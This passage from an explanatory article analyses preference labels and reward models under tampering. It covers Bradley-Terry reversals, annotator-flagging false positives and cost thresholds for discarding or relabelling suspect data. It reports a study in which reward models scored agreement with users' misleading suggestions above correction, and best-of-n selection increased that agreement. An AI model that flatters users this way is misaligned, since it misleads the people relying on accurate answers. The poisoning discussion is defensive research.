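| Agree 1 and Correct 2 | 4.2% | 12.6% | 50% |
| Agree 2 and Correct 1 | 62.5% | 35.6% | 47% |
| Agree 2 and Correct 2 | 20.8% | 98.0% | 58% |

The weighted average of the true log-odds is 0.316 in favour of the agreeing responses. But the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the agreeing responses an average score 0.066 lower than the correcting responses.

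This reversal depends on comparing log-odds. The agreeing responses win only 48.4 per cent of the weighted comparisons, so the fitted scores and the average win rate both slightly favour correction. The true log-odds favour agreement only because Agree 2 beats Correct 2 so often. The example also requires extreme intransitivity. Agree 2 beats Correct 2 98 per cent of the time, Correct 2 beats Correct 1 94.4 per cent, and Correct 1 beats Agree 2 64.4 per cent. The triangle sum is 2.57, above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings.

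Shapira and colleagues also prove when such a reversal can't happen. Suppose every true and predicted win rate between the groups lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average. If the true log-odds favour agreement by more than

ε / (δ(1 − δ))

then the fitted scores must favour it too. In the example, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the average log-odds would have to exceed about 8.8. If all the rates were between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error was 0.02, log-odds of 0.125 would be enough.

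Whether a reward model scores agreement above correction affects how a system behaves. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions that included a misleading suggestion from the user. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the models gave responses that agreed with the suggestion a higher average score than responses that corrected it. Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger set then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Some of the score difference may reflect writing style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of response. Labellers who honestly favour agreement could also produce such scores, so removing tampered labels would not necessarily solve the problem.

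### Most flagged annotators may be honest

A project may also have to decide what to do about individual annotators. Suppose 2 per cent of them are malicious, and a test flags 90 per cent of malicious annotators and 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 annotators, it flags 18 of the 20 malicious ones and 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged annotators, about 16 per cent, are malicious.

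If the project bans all 116 people, it reduces the malicious share of its workforce from 2 to 0.2 per cent but falsely accuses 98 of them. If the test reacts to unusual opinions, all 98 could share the same minority view.

A second test with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. An annotator who failed both would then have a 62 per cent chance of being malicious. The chance would be lower if both tests reacted to the same unusual opinion.

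### When to act as if there was an attack

Let p be the probability of an attack, D the cost of wrongly discarding honest data, and T the cost of wrongly trusting corrupted data. If correct decisions cost nothing, discarding has an expected cost of (1 − p)D and trusting has an expected cost of pT. Discarding is cheaper when pT > (1 − p)D, which means

p > D / (D + T)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the analyst should act as if there was an attack when its probability exceeds 50 per cent. If trusting corrupted data is three times as harmful as discarding good data, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. When a flagged annotator has a 16 per cent chance of being malicious, discarding the labels makes sense only if wrongly trusting them would be more than about five times as harmful as wrongly discarding them.

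The formula assumes that discarding or changing labels fully repairs an attack. But in the 2/3 cycle, reversing 140 labels on the wrong pair can promote the worst response. If the analyst knows that someone attacked one pair but has no idea which, the loss in score after the repair is equally likely to be 0, 0.69 or 1.39, an average of 0.69. Picking a response at random has the same average loss, so the repair is no better than leaving the tie alone.

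If a repair after a real attack still leaves an average cost of R, the threshold becomes D / (D + T − R), provided R is less than T. In the example, R equals T, so an uninformed repair can't reduce the expected cost even if an attack is certain.

### Holding labels back

An analyst doesn't have to choose immediately between trusting and discarding data. Another option is to hold the suspect labels back while independent labellers check them. Suppose this costs W and reveals whether there was an attack. It is then the cheapest option when

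W/T < p < 1 − W/D

The table gives the expected costs if wrongly discarding honest data costs 10 units, wrongly trusting corrupted data costs 30, and relabelling costs 2.

| Probability of an attack | Trust | Discard | Hold back and relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 16% | 4.8 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 66% | 19.8 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Without relabelling, the analyst should discard the data if the probability of an attack is above 25 per cent. If relabelling is available, holding the data back for it gives the lowest expected loss when that probability is between about 7 and 80 per cent. A 1 per cent chance that relabelling leads to the wrong decision raises its expected loss only from 2 to 2.15 when the probability of an attack is 25 per cent. But if relabelling itself adds a loss of more than 7.5 units, it is never the best option.

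The project must keep the original labels and account records so that it can restore the data if they prove honest. It also needs to wait before training the final system, because training without the held-back labels would produce the same bias as deleting them. This wait may delay the system's release.

Banning an annotator requires stronger evidence than holding back their labels. Once the project has stopped using a suspect's labels, leaving the account open does less harm, but a wrongful ban can still cost an honest annotator their income. If a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm and leaving a malicious account open does 20, a ban is justified only when the probability that the annotator is malicious exceeds about 83 per cent. The project can keep paying the 116 flagged annotators while it checks a sample of their work.
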